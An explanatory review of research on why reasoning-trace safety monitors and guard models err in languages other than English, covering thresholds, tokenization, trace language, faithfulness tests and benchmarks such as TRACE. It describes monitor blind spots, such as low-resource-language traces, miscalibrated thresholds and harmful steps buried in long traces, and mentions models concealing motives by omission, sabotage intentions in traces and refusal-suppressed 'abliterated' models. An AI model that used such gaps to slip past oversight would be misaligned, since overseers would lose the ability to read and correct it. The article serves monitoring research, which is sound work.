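# Which linguistic properties make reasoning-trace monitors fail outside English

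## How a reasoning-trace monitor works and what differs between languages

A reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer. A reasoning-trace monitor is an automated system that reads this text and decides whether to flag it for signs of harm or misbehaviour. Developers have built and tested most of these monitors in English, along with the safety classifiers that many of them use. But people also use language models in many other languages, which differ from English in the amount of text available for training, script, how software splits text into pieces, how words are formed, and word order. Any of these differences might lead a monitor to miss harmful reasoning or flag harmless reasoning. The remedy depends on which difference is responsible. For example, more training data may do little to fix errors caused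 by the writing system.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) makes the best-known case for monitoring traces. This position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities calls such monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. Part of its argument concerns the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Information passes upward through a Transformer's stack of layers and can return from a late layer to an early one only through the text already written. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, and researchers have found stated intentions to hack or sabotage a task in some models' traces.

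The point about working memory holds for any language, since it concerns the flow of information and not its wording. The claim that people can by default understand what the model writes depends on habits that models learn from human text during training, so it is presumably less well supported for languages with less of that text. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that a trace can look benign while the incriminating reasoning happens elsewhere in the network.

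### From a trace to a decision

Three kinds of system do most of the judging. One is the guard model, a classifier trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, Meta's widely used family of guard models, writes one of those two words as its first token (tokens are the pieces into which a model's text is divided). *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), a study of guard models in Taiwan, shows how to turn the probability of that word into a graded score. If the guard writes "unsafe" with probability 0.8, the unsafe score is 0.8, and if it writes "safe" with probability 0.8, the unsafe score is 0.2. The threshold is the score at which the decision changes from pass to flag. In ordinary use, the guard writes whichever word is more probable, so the threshold is about 0.5 even if nobody chose that value.

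Some guards let users choose where to draw the line between safe and unsafe text. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two modes of the same guard, a strict one that counts controversial text as unsafe and a loose one that counts it as safe. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) presents a small guard for prompts in Bangla (Bengali) that uses numeric thresholds. It refuses a prompt if the unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it for review if the classifier's uncertainty reaches 0.45, and otherwise allows it. The developers chose these values on held-out examples to balance missed harm against false alarms, and they keep a second setting of 0.35 for users who want to catch more harm.

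An LLM judge is a general language model given written instructions to grade another model's text, often on a scale from 1 to 5. A reward model gives a response a continuous score for quality or safety, usually without a written rubric, because it learned the standard in training. A high reward means approval, whereas a high unsafe score from a guard means the opposite, so a reward model that scores a language too generously lets more responses through. Someone has to choose which grades or rewards count as passing before either can be used to make a decision.

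All three guards can serve as trace monitors if they are given the user's prompt and the reasoning trace, instead of the prompt alone or the prompt and an answer, as they normally are.

### Counting the errors

A monitor can go wrong in two ways, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a benchmark that tests guards on traces, define a rate for each. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the monitor flags as unsafe. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe items that it passes as safe. Chu and colleagues give enough detail to work both out for Llama Guard 3 on 665 Taiwanese prompts, a fifth of them unsafe. (These are prompts and not traces, but the arithmetic is the same.)

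| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 75 | 58 | 133 |
| Safe prompts | 14 | 518 | 532 |

The guard wrongly flags 14 of the 532 safe prompts, a false positive rate of 2.6%, and misses 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts, a false negative rate of 43.6%. It labels 593 of the 665 prompts correctly, so its accuracy is 89% despite the high false negative rate.

F1 is a single figure that gives correct passes no credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are really unsafe, here 75 of 89) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, here 75 of 133). In terms of the counts,

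F1 = 2 × 75 / (2 × 75 + 14 + 58) = 0.68.

Comparing F1 between languages requires care because F1 depends on how common unsafe items are. In the full Taiwanese dataset, only 7.18% of prompts are unsafe, and a guard with the error rates above would score about 0.59 on a sample with that mix. If one language's test set has a smaller share of unsafe items than another's, F1 can differ even when the monitor errs at the same rates in both.

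Both error rates also depend on the threshold. To remove that dependence, researchers compute the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over every possible threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, uses this area as its main measure. It measures how well a guard ranks unsafe text above safe text, but not whether the threshold in use suits every language, so a monitor may score well and still miss a lot of unsafe text in practice.

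### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) contains the most developed set of tests for reasoning traces. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheats on a task or relies on a hint. Monitorability therefore depends on both how capable the monitor is and how easy the model is to read. The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, built to three designs.

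An intervention evaluation changes the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and tests whether the monitor can identify from the trace why the model's behaviour changed. Process evaluations use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor has to predict a feature of the result that testers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

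OpenAI scores the results with g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives its basic form as the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, or (1 − false negative rate) × (1 − false positive rate). The Taiwanese counts would give 0.56 × 0.97 = 0.55. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. Unlike F1, g-mean² does not depend on the share of unsafe items.

Intervention tests need to account for wrong answers the model would have given anyway. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 60% of the time with a hint and 15% of the time without one. The hint accounts for 45 of those 60 points, so in a quarter of the cases there may be no influence for a monitor to find. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, the public release of much of the suite, that the score uses this ratio and is unreliable where the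 intervention had no real effect. They therefore sample 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without, use some of them to decide whether the effect is real, and compute the score on the rest. Under the older procedure, one test appeared to show monitorability falling late in a training run, but with the new filter the late results were too noisy to report. The same problem could affect tests in several languages, because a hint in a language the model handles badly may have no effect, and the resulting low score would not reflect the monitor's performance.

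OpenAI found that monitors do better with the trace than with actions and answers alone in almost every setting, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. Other developers have begun to use the released tests. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies them to the model Beam. But OpenAI reports comparisons across reasoning effort, training and model size, not languages. Most multilingual evidence comes from guards and judges that read prompts and answers. This evidence applies only imperfectly to traces, because a trace may describe a harmful method only to reject it, and may be in a different language from the prompt.

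### Five ways in which languages differ

A short sentence that might well appear in the trace of a model working on someone's computer shows most of the differences.

| Language | Sentence | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|
| English | I will not delete the files | I, will, not, delete, the, file + s |
| Turkish | Dosyaları silmeyeceğim | dosya (file) + lar (plural) + ı (object); sil (delete) + me (not) + yeceğ (will) + im (I) |
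| Japanese | ファイルを削除しない | fairu (file), o (object), sakujo (deletion), shi (do) + nai (not) |

**Morphology** is the way a language builds words from smaller meaningful parts. The Turkish sentence has two words where the English has six, because Turkish adds endings to a stem. The negation is the syllable *me* inside the verb. Without it the verb is *sileceğim*, "I will delete", so a harmless plan and a harmful one differ by only three letters in the middle of a word. Japanese leaves out "I", the plural and any separate mark of the future, so the reader has to infer them from context.

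**Word order** also differs. English puts the verb before its object and "not" before the verb. Turkish and Japanese put the object first and the verb last. In the Japanese sentence, the negation comes last, so a reader who stops after *sakujo* knows that the sentence is about deleting files but not whether they will be deleted.

**Script** is the writing system. Turkish uses the Latin alphabet with a few extra letters. The Japanese sentence mixes three scripts: katakana for the borrowed word "file", kanji for "deletion", and hiragana for the grammar. Computers use different numbers of bytes to store characters from different scripts. In *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, a survey of why models do worse in some languages, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) note that an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic one two and a Chinese character three. Japanese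 characters also take three. The Japanese sentence has ten characters and takes 30 bytes, against 27 for the English, so dense writing can sometimes make up for much of the difference in bytes per character.

**Fertility** is the average number of tokens per word that a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produces. It varies widely between languages, but it can exaggerate how much longer a sentence is in one language than in another. If a tokenizer gives each of the six English words one token and cuts the two Turkish words into eight pieces in total, fertility is 1 for English and 4 for Turkish, although the Turkish sentence is only a third longer in tokens. Japanese does not put spaces between words, so its fertility depends on what is counted as a word. A trace that is longer only because the tokenizer splits its language into more tokens contains no more reasoning than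 a shorter one, so the finding that longer traces are easier to monitor may not apply to it.

**Resource level** is how much text in a language is available for training. It is the only property that the example sentence cannot show. Researchers often estimate it from the language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Common Crawl uses a program that can identify 160 languages and counts each page under its main language, so the count misses all other languages and the second language of a mixed page. The share is also a guide only to a model's general training text. A guard is trained further on examples labelled safe or unsafe, and these may include little text in a language that is common on the web.

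### Why the properties are hard to separate

Tasawong and colleagues tested guards in seven Southeast Asian languages and found that they did worst in Tamil and Burmese. Both languages have far less web text than English, use their own scripts with three-byte characters, and put the verb last. Tamil also builds long words from many endings. Resource level, script, fertility and word order would each predict this result, so we can't tell from it which of them matters. Thai is slight evidence against script as the cause, since it also has its own script and was not among the two worst, but it also has more web text and a subject-verb-object order much like English.

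These properties overlap partly because some of them cause others. Tokenizers learn their vocabulary from text by merging sequences that occur often. As Shani and colleagues explain, widespread languages in Latin script therefore get long, informative tokens, while many other scripts are split into short fragments. High fertility is partly an effect of low resource level and of script. It also affects training, because if developers allot a language a fixed number of tokens, the language gets less content when its text is split into small fragments. Rich morphology adds to the problem because each stem appears in many forms and any given form is rare.

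In the studies the survey reviews, gaps between languages often shrink when researchers equalise segmentation, encoding and the amount of training content. This is evidence against the idea that some languages are inherently harder for machines. However, most of these studies measure general language ability, so they do not settle what happens when a guard applies a safety rule.

Experimenters have imperfect ways to separate the effects of these properties. Parallel text, which is the same content in several languages, removes differences in subject matter, but all five properties can still vary together. Romanized text, such as Bengali in Latin letters, changes the script and keeps the words and grammar, but it also changes fertility, and there may be far less text in that form.

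### Four points where a failure can enter

The linguistic properties describe the text. A separate matter is where in the process things go wrong, and there are four places to look.

A reasoning trace may not be in the same language as the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models tend strongly toward certain languages when reasoning, even when instructed to use another. If a Turkish question produces an English trace, a test that reports the result as "Turkish" has measured the monitor's performance on English traces.

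The trace may also lack the evidence the monitor needs. Guan and colleagues call this a failure of faithfulness, which is the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the model's answer. They add that a trace can leave things out and still be perfectly monitorable. For example, a model doing long multiplication need not write that 2 × 2 = 4, because the monitor can fill in that step. Omissions do harm when the monitor cannot fill in what is missing, and models may well leave out more in languages they write less well.

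A monitor may also fail to understand evidence that is in the trace, which Guan and colleagues call a failure of legibility. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between a trace's "coverage" and its "legibility". Legibility depends on the reader. A Turkish trace that any Turkish speaker could follow is illegible to a monitor that misses the negative suffix *me* in *silmeyeceğim* ("I will not delete").

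The monitor's last step is to compare the score with a threshold. A guard might give unsafe English traces scores between 0.6 and 0.9 and safe ones scores below 0.4. If it ranks traces equally well in another language but scores each one 0.3 lower, a threshold of 0.5 will catch every unsafe trace in English and miss most of them in the other language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in judges and reward models tested on parallel text. Some evaluators picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, yet their acceptance rates under a single threshold differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

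Simple checks can distinguish some of these faults. If a good English translation of the trace lets the monitor catch what it had missed, the evidence was present and the fault was in comprehension or the threshold. If the area under the precision-recall curve is equal in two languages but the false negative rates differ, the threshold is the likely cause. If neither translation nor a lower threshold helps, the trace probably never contained the evidence.

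### Telling a systematic failure from an accident

A failure is systematic if it recurs across monitors and datasets, has a predictable direction, and remains when other causes are held fixed. Other failures have incidental causes, the most obvious being mistranslated test items. Tasawong and colleagues point out that many multilingual safety benchmarks are machine translations of English data with little checking, and that machine translation is poor for languages with little available text. If an English threat is translated into Burmese as a harmless remark but keeps its "unsafe" label, a guard that correctly passes it is scored as having missed a threat.

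Bad translations are more common in lower-resource languages, so every guard tested on the same benchmark will seem to fail in those languages, and in the same direction. A failure that recurs across guards in the same direction is therefore weak evidence on its own that a linguistic property is responsible. The case depends mostly on holding other causes fixed.

In their Taiwanese study, Chu and colleagues found that about 69% of Llama Guard's misses were prompts phrased as a gossipy mock question common in Taiwanese internet slang, and they describe the errors as systematic. On the same 665 prompts, Qwen3Guard in strict mode had the opposite weakness, raising 21 false alarms, 18 of them over political topics. Because the two guards err in opposite directions, their errors are better evidence of what each guard learned from than of how Mandarin affects monitoring. Slang is also not one of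 the five properties.

Zhou and colleagues found that all eight evaluators in their main experiment scored the same content differently depending on its language. The evaluators largely agreed on which languages scored highest, and these tended to be languages with less web text. Professionals translated the texts, so mistranslation is an unlikely explanation. Language still predicted the score after the researchers controlled for how uncertain the model was about the text. However, the highest-scoring languages, including Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, differ from English in both script and resource level, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

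## What models write when made to reason in another language

How well a monitor reads Bengali matters only if models write Bengali traces, and they often don't, even when the user writes in Bengali and asks for a Bengali trace. Forcing a model to reason in a language other than English also tends to make its reasoning worse, especially in languages with little training text.

Zhao and colleagues measured both effects in eight models that anyone can download. DeepSeek made six of them by training smaller models on the output of its reasoning model R1. Four of these six build on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two on Meta's Llama 3. Their names give the base and the size, so R1-Qwen-14B has 14 billion parameters. The other two models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

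The questions came from two datasets that contain the same questions in several languages. MMMLU has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects in 15 languages, and the researchers sampled the same 250 in each. MGSM has 250 primary-school maths problems in English, translated by hand into ten other languages. Every question has one right answer, so the researchers could score answers without an LLM judge, which might favour some languages.

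### Asking for a language and forcing one

Zhao and colleagues set the language of the trace in two ways. One is an explicit instruction in the prompt, such as the German for "Please always think in German". The other, "prompt hacking", goes further: they write the opening of the trace themselves, using a German sentence that says the model will now think in German. The model then continues the trace, usually in the same language.

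To see whether this worked, they split each trace into sentences and ran a language-identification program over them. Language compliance is the share of the trace in the requested language. These are the results for R1-Qwen-14B on MMMLU:

| Language | Compliance, instructed | Compliance, forced | Accuracy, instructed | Accuracy, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
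| French | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Korean | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Hindi | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Bengali | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Swahili | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Yoruba | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Each accuracy figure is based on 250 questions, so a gap of four or five points may be due to chance. In English, for example, the forced opening doesn't change the language of the trace, yet accuracy is four points lower. The 22-point drop in Bengali is far too large to be chance. In Korean, accuracy hardly dropped.

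Korean, like Bengali, has its own script and puts the verb last. Swahili and Yoruba use the Latin alphabet and put the verb before the object, as English does, but the model did worst in them. Script and word order therefore seem to be poor explanations for weak reasoning, and resource level seems to be a better one. When the model was told to reason in Swahili, about 90% of its sentences were in English and accuracy was still only 0.32, so it probably also misunderstood many of the questions.

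How switching from English affects accuracy also depends on the model. Forcing models to reason in Bengali raised the accuracy of R1-Llama-70B from 0.51 to 0.62 and that of Qwen3-32B from 0.51 to 0.65. In Yoruba, all eight models lost accuracy, by between 2 and 22 points.

### The language a monitor ends up reading

When explicitly told to reason in another language, Qwen3-14B still wrote 89% to 97% of the sentences in its MMMLU traces in English, for every language except Chinese. Other models were less consistent. R1-Qwen-7B wrote 95% of its sentences in German when asked to, but the larger R1-Qwen-14B wrote only 17%. R1-Qwen-32B wrote 5% of its sentences in French on the exam questions and 97% on the maths problems. The user's language alone is therefore not enough to infer the language of a trace.

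*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B still defaulted to English when tested in Japanese. The paper counted a trace as Japanese if it contained even one hiragana character. By that lenient standard, 33% to 43% of the traces were Japanese on three sets of Japanese tasks, and none were on five sets of English tasks. Qwen3 dates from 2025, though, and neither study covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so whether those models still default to English is an open question.

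If a model reasons mostly in English even when the user writes in Bengali, a monitor serving Bengali users reads mostly English traces. The monitor's weakness in Bengali may then matter little for reading the trace, though it still needs Bengali to understand the user's request. Experiments that give a monitor Bengali traces apply instead to models that reason in the user's language or that someone has made reason in Bengali. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can do this easily, often by adding one sentence at the start of the trace.

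Training can also change the language a model reasons in by default. Jinnai used reinforcement learning to reward Japanese traces. This failed with Qwen3-8B. After 4,000 training steps, 6 of 192 sampled traces contained Japanese, and after 15,000 steps it was again 6 of 192. With Swallow, a version of the same model further trained on a large amount of Japanese text, the traces were entirely Japanese within a few hundred steps. The resulting model reasoned in Japanese even when the task was in English, so a monitor can also receive a non-English trace for an English task.

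That model began 643 of its 758 traces (84.8%) with a question about whether it was permitted to solve this kind of problem. The problems were ordinary maths, science and programming questions, and Jinnai regards the phrase as an accident of training. A monitor that treats talk of permission as a sign that the model suspects something is wrong would raise a false alarm on most of the model's traces.

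### Moving a trace from one language to another

A model could answer poorly in Telugu because it misreads the question or because it reasons badly afterwards. To tell these apart, Zhao and colleagues took the finished trace a model had written for the Telugu version of a maths problem, attached it to the Chinese version, and had the model answer immediately.

When R1-Qwen-14B was forced to reason in a particular language, its accuracy depended much more on that language than on the language of the question. Accuracy stayed between 32% and 42% with Telugu traces and between 74% and 88% with Chinese traces, whatever the question's language. Forcing a Telugu trace lowered accuracy on Chinese questions to 40%, while forcing a Chinese trace raised accuracy on Telugu questions to 87%.

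This places most of the fault in the trace, but a finished trace on a school maths problem usually states the answer, so the experiment largely measures how often the trace reached the correct one. The effect of the question's language did not follow resource level either. Given English traces, the model answered 85% of Telugu questions correctly but only 70% of German ones.

In another version of the experiment, the forced traces were first run through Google Translate so that the model always received English. Translation should have helped if the Telugu traces contained sound reasoning that the model could not follow in Telugu. Zhao and colleagues write that it usually did help, for both Swahili and Telugu, but their figures support this only weakly. Averaged over the eleven question languages, accuracy rose from about 31% to 32% with Swahili traces and fell from about 39% to 35% with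 Telugu traces. The reasoning in these traces was mostly wrong before translation. An English monitor given translated traces could read that reasoning, but could not recover steps that the model never wrote.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether traces in related languages are interchangeable. They divided the number of problems the model gets right both before and after the swap by the number it gets right in at least one of the two cases. The average was 0.71 for pairs of Indo-European languages and 0.55 for other pairs, but nearly all of this gap came from Swahili and Telugu, two languages with little training text. Without them, the averages were 0.72 and 0.71.

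### Missing steps and endless loops

*Beyond Input Understanding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept each maths problem in English and changed only the language of the trace, again by writing its opening words. Qwen3-4B solved 53.6% of the medium-difficulty problems when it reasoned in English. It averaged 44.5% across high-resource languages such as French, Japanese and Korean, and 2.0% across Swahili and Telugu. When the problems were in Swahili and Telugu and the traces were in English, it solved 29.2%, so writing in the low-resource languages reduced accuracy far more than reading them did.

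When reasoning in Swahili or Telugu, the same model still solved 62.4% of easy problems but only 1.2% of hard ones. This is somewhat reassuring for safety, because a model of this kind could hardly carry out a harmful plan with many dependent steps while reasoning in Swahili. It would lose much of its ability by switching to a language that monitors handle poorly.

To find out what had gone wrong in the traces, Zhang and colleagues compared them with English solutions. For each problem, one model wrote five reference solutions and another, GPT-5.4, turned each into a graph. The nodes are checkable facts, such as "16 − 3 − 4 = 9", and arrows connect each fact to the ones it depends on. GPT-5.4 then marked each fact as established, attempted, wrong or missing in the foreign-language trace. The table gives three of the resulting scores for Qwen3-4B on medium problems. A dependency counts as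 kept if the trace establishes both facts in a workable order. Harmful steps include contradicting a known fact and repeating something needlessly.

| Language of trace | Facts established | Dependencies kept | Harmful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| French | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Telugu | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Swahili | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

In one Swahili trace, a skipped subtraction makes every later step wrong. The problem starts with 1,000 objects and uses up a quarter of them, or 250. The next step concerns a third of the remainder, but the model never calculates that 750 remain and takes a third of 250 instead.

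In gaps like this, the model seems not to have done the missing step at all. It is a more serious problem for monitoring when a model reaches the right answer through steps it did not write down, and the results are fairly reassuring about that. When models reasoned in another language and answered correctly, their traces established 91% of the facts on average, compared with 36% when they answered wrongly. Most of the correct traces probably came from better-resourced languages, so the average is weaker evidence about Swahili.

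These scores also depend on GPT-5.4's ability to read the traces. When people audited 240 cases, their scores had a correlation above 0.95 with the automatic ones. A strong model can evidently follow mathematics in languages that a small model writes badly. The same may not be true of statements of intent, which vary more between languages than equations do.

Some traces fail because they repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Zhang and colleagues checked for repetition a quarter of the way through and restarted the trace if they found it. Accuracy in Swahili rose from 4.8% to 35.2%, so loops had caused much of the failure there. In Telugu it rose only from 8.0% to 8.8%.

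Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, found a similar change in the kind of error. They gave R1-Llama-70B competition maths problems in nine languages and had it reason either in English or in the language of the problem. Failures to produce proper output, such as endless repetition, made up 0.7% of its errors when it reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the language of the problem. The weakness persisted in larger models, as the 32-billion-parameter R1-Qwen model reasoning in any of the nine languages did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one reasoning in English.

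### What more training text changes

Changing the training data for one language isolates resource level better than comparing languages does, because the script and grammar stay the same. Jinnai's two Japanese models are one such comparison. Barua and colleagues provide another by training copies of a Qwen3 base model on either 20,000 English traces or 1,000 traces machine-translated into the test language. In Telugu, the small translated set raised accuracy on general exam questions from 15.5% to 34.0%, and on competition maths from 3.3% to 15.3%.

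Training on a thousand machine-translated examples doubled the score in Telugu, which should not have happened if script or grammar set a firm limit on how well these models reason in the language. This is the best evidence in these studies that a shortage of training text causes bad traces. It concerns only how models write traces, and a monitor could still have trouble reading Telugu script or word endings.

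The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Barua and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 with a version trained further on English and Chinese mathematics, after giving both the same training in English reasoning. The mathematical version was slightly better at solving Chinese problems when it reasoned in English. When it had to reason in Chinese, its accuracy on a standard set of maths problems was only 39.8%, against 76.2% for the ordinary version, despite its extra training in Chinese. Translated traces did not help every language. In French, they lowered accuracy on the exam questions from 66.2% to 59.5%, presumably because the model could already make good use of the much larger English set.

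### Signs of good reasoning that do not carry over

A monitor trained on English traces may learn what careful reasoning looks like in English and apply the same standard to other languages. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) tested how far the signs of good reasoning in English hold in other languages. They measured 16 features of maths traces in ten languages, including the number of steps, the logical validity of each step, and the share of steps spent on planning, calculation or self-checking. For each feature, they compared the predicted accuracy of traces one standard deviation above the average with that of traces one standard deviation below it.

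Most features had the same relationship to correctness in most languages. Traces in which more steps contributed to the final answer were more likely to be correct, while the number of steps made almost no difference. For some features, the relationship reversed between languages. On school maths, more self-checking was associated with correct answers in English but with wrong ones in Swahili and Telugu. On competition problems, logically valid steps were strongly associated with correct answers in English but sometimes with wrong ones in other languages.

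A second analysis searched the traces for recurring patterns without a prepared list. English traces that reconsidered the meaning of the problem were 24 percentage points more accurate than those that did not, while Bengali traces that questioned the problem statement were 39 points less accurate. Reconsidering the problem probably catches mistakes in English, whereas in Bengali it is probably a sign that the model has misread the problem. A monitor could therefore mistake expressions of doubt caused by poor comprehension for careful deliberation.

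These are correlations. GPT-4o supplied many of the labels, and people checked them in only some of the languages. The features also predict whether an answer is right, but a right answer doesn't show that the model is honest or its plan is safe, because a trace can be full of valid, useful steps towards something harmful.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace

If models write worse traces in other languages, those traces may also reveal less about how the model reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this by damaging the traces. In the truncation test, they removed the first, middle or last third of a trace and had the model answer from the rest. In the error-injection test, they changed a number in the last sentence, as if changing the price of a shirt from 18 dollars to 23. If the model's answer stays the same after such changes, the model may not have used the trace to reach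 it.

The clearest result is how often the model's answer matched the false number. For three sizes of R1-Qwen on MGSM, the shares were:

| Language of trace | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Bengali | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Thai | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Swahili | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Larger models stopped copying the error in English but still copied it in the other languages. Zhao and colleagues conclude that answers depend more on the trace in those languages than in English. A Thai trace may therefore predict the model's answer better than an English one, even if its reasoning is weaker.

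The pattern has exceptions. The smaller R1 models depended on the trace about as much in English as in other languages. R1-Llama-70B copied the false number less often in Chinese (0.07) than in English (0.24). The Qwen3 models rarely copied it in any language. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because these models had seen the problems during training.

Truncation also affected accuracy in languages other than English. Removing the last third of each trace reduced R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy by 27% of its original value in English, 25% in Thai and Bengali, and 16% in Chinese. In Telugu, removing any third of the trace raised accuracy by 22 to 36 percentage points. Perhaps many complete Telugu traces had reached the length limit without an answer, and cutting them gave the model a chance to state one.

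Copying a false number is also an ambiguous sign of faithfulness. The trace still contained the earlier steps, which often contradicted the altered ending. A model that detected the contradiction and answered correctly was using its trace well, but its answer was scored as independent of the trace. Some of the difference between English and Thai may therefore reflect how well the model checks its work in each language.

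Another possibility is latent reasoning, in which the model works out the answer in its internal layers and the written steps contribute little. Ki and colleagues raise it to explain why none of their 16 features predicted success on English school maths, although many did in other languages. They cite a 2026 study by Yihong Liu and others, which found that models can compute an answer internally and then use the trace mainly to state it, especially in English and on easy problems. If so, traces on easy tasks are least reliable as evidence in English, and a model working in Swahili has to do more of its reasoning in the trace. But models get nearly all of these problems right in English, which leaves little variation for any feature to predict. Damaging the traces of harder problems would be a better test, but the models in these studies often fail on such problems in low-resource languages.

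Truncation and error injection cannot show whether a trace leaves out a motive, because they only change what the model wrote and measure the effect on its answer. Suppose hidden instructions tell a purchasing assistant to favour one supplier. Its trace compares three suppliers' prices, omits a cheaper fourth, and recommends the favoured one. Altering a price in the trace would change the recommendation, so the assistant would pass as faithful even though the trace never gives its reason for leaving out the fourth supplier.

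Finding such omissions requires an intervention evaluation like OpenAI's, in which testers plant an influence. Zhao and colleagues planted none, and the later studies of trace quality mostly score whether models correctly answer maths and exam questions, which give a model little reason to hide anything. These studies offer evidence that models depend heavily on what they write in Thai or Swahili, but they don't show whether models would write down a motive they had reason to conceal.

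## Eighteen guard models on English and Chinese reasoning traces

A monitor can fail by misreading a trace, even a complete one. TRACE, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, tests 18 guard models directly on English and Chinese reasoning traces. All 18 scored higher in Chinese, the opposite of what we would expect if a non-Latin script were itself a handicap. However, much or all of the gap may come from the make-up of the test set.

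### The test set

Wu and colleagues took 1,993 prompts from two public datasets. The unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, which covers nine categories of harm and includes requests disguised with ten kinds of attack, and the safe ones come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers sampled 1% of each category in each language separately, so the Chinese prompts are not translations of the English ones.

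Four models responded to the prompts: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma-4-E4B, and an "abliterated" copy of each, edited to suppress refusals. The copies provide more cases of a model complying with a harmful request. After discarding cases with a missing trace or answer, the researchers had 5,000 of a possible 7,972 triples of prompt, trace and answer.

Three larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5, labelled each part of a triple as safe or unsafe, and the majority label was used. Each model also had to quote the words that supported its label. If no model on the majority side gave an exact quotation, people labelled the item instead. People also relabelled 1,000 random triples as a check. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, was 0.84 between their labels and the benchmark's. 57% of the prompts, 46% of the traces and 45% of the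 answers were labelled unsafe.

### Why traces are harder to judge

Averaged over the 18 guards, F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 100) was 75.75 on prompts, 70.53 on answers and 66.31 on traces. Fourteen guards had the same order of scores, but the size of the drop varied widely. WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, fell from 86 on prompts to 60 on traces. Alibaba's Octopus fell only from 83 to 80, though its developers had trained it on data from S-Eval, the source of the unsafe prompts.

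Part of the gap between prompts and traces arises because F1 rises with the share of unsafe items, which is higher among the prompts. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, another Alibaba guard and the best on traces, scored 84 on traces and 88 on prompts. It missed 13.65% of the unsafe traces and flagged 15.77% of the safe ones. With the same error rates, it would score 86 or 87 on a set with the same share of unsafe items as the prompts, so the difference in shares explains at least half of its four-point gap. Comparing traces with answers is fairer because their unsafe shares are almost equal and the same models wrote both in response to the same prompts.

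Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, found a larger gap between answers and traces. They collected 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial models, and three safety experts labelled them. About half were unsafe. The published results cover six moderation tools and three of the models, and every tool did worse on traces than on answers for all three. On text from xAI's Grok-3, for example, Llama Guard 4 scored 44.7 on answers and 29.3 on traces.

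Li and colleagues' explanation is that traces are long and often change direction. Unsafe answers in two standard test sets mostly have fewer than 500 tokens, whereas unsafe traces can exceed 3,000. Traces also contain many more words such as "wait", "but" and "however", which often mark a change of direction. A harmful method can therefore appear in the middle of a trace that ends with a refusal, and a guard trained on finished answers may give too much weight to the ending.

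The researchers tested whether guards do better on shorter pieces by cutting 200 traces into 100-token windows and running the guards on each window. They counted a trace as unsafe if a guard flagged any of its windows. F1 rose from 50.7 to 76.7 for Llama Guard 4 and from 63.9 to 85.3 for WildGuard. This supports their explanation, but counting any flagged window gives a guard many more chances to raise a false alarm, and F1 alone doesn't show how many it raised. A 100-token window would also hold less reasoning in a language that the tokenizer splits into more tokens.

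Length can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 3.7's traces had a median length of 182 tokens. Among its unsafe traces of up to 128 tokens, the tools caught only 4% to 36%. These traces often presented a harmful request as medical or workplace-safety education while including details someone could misuse.

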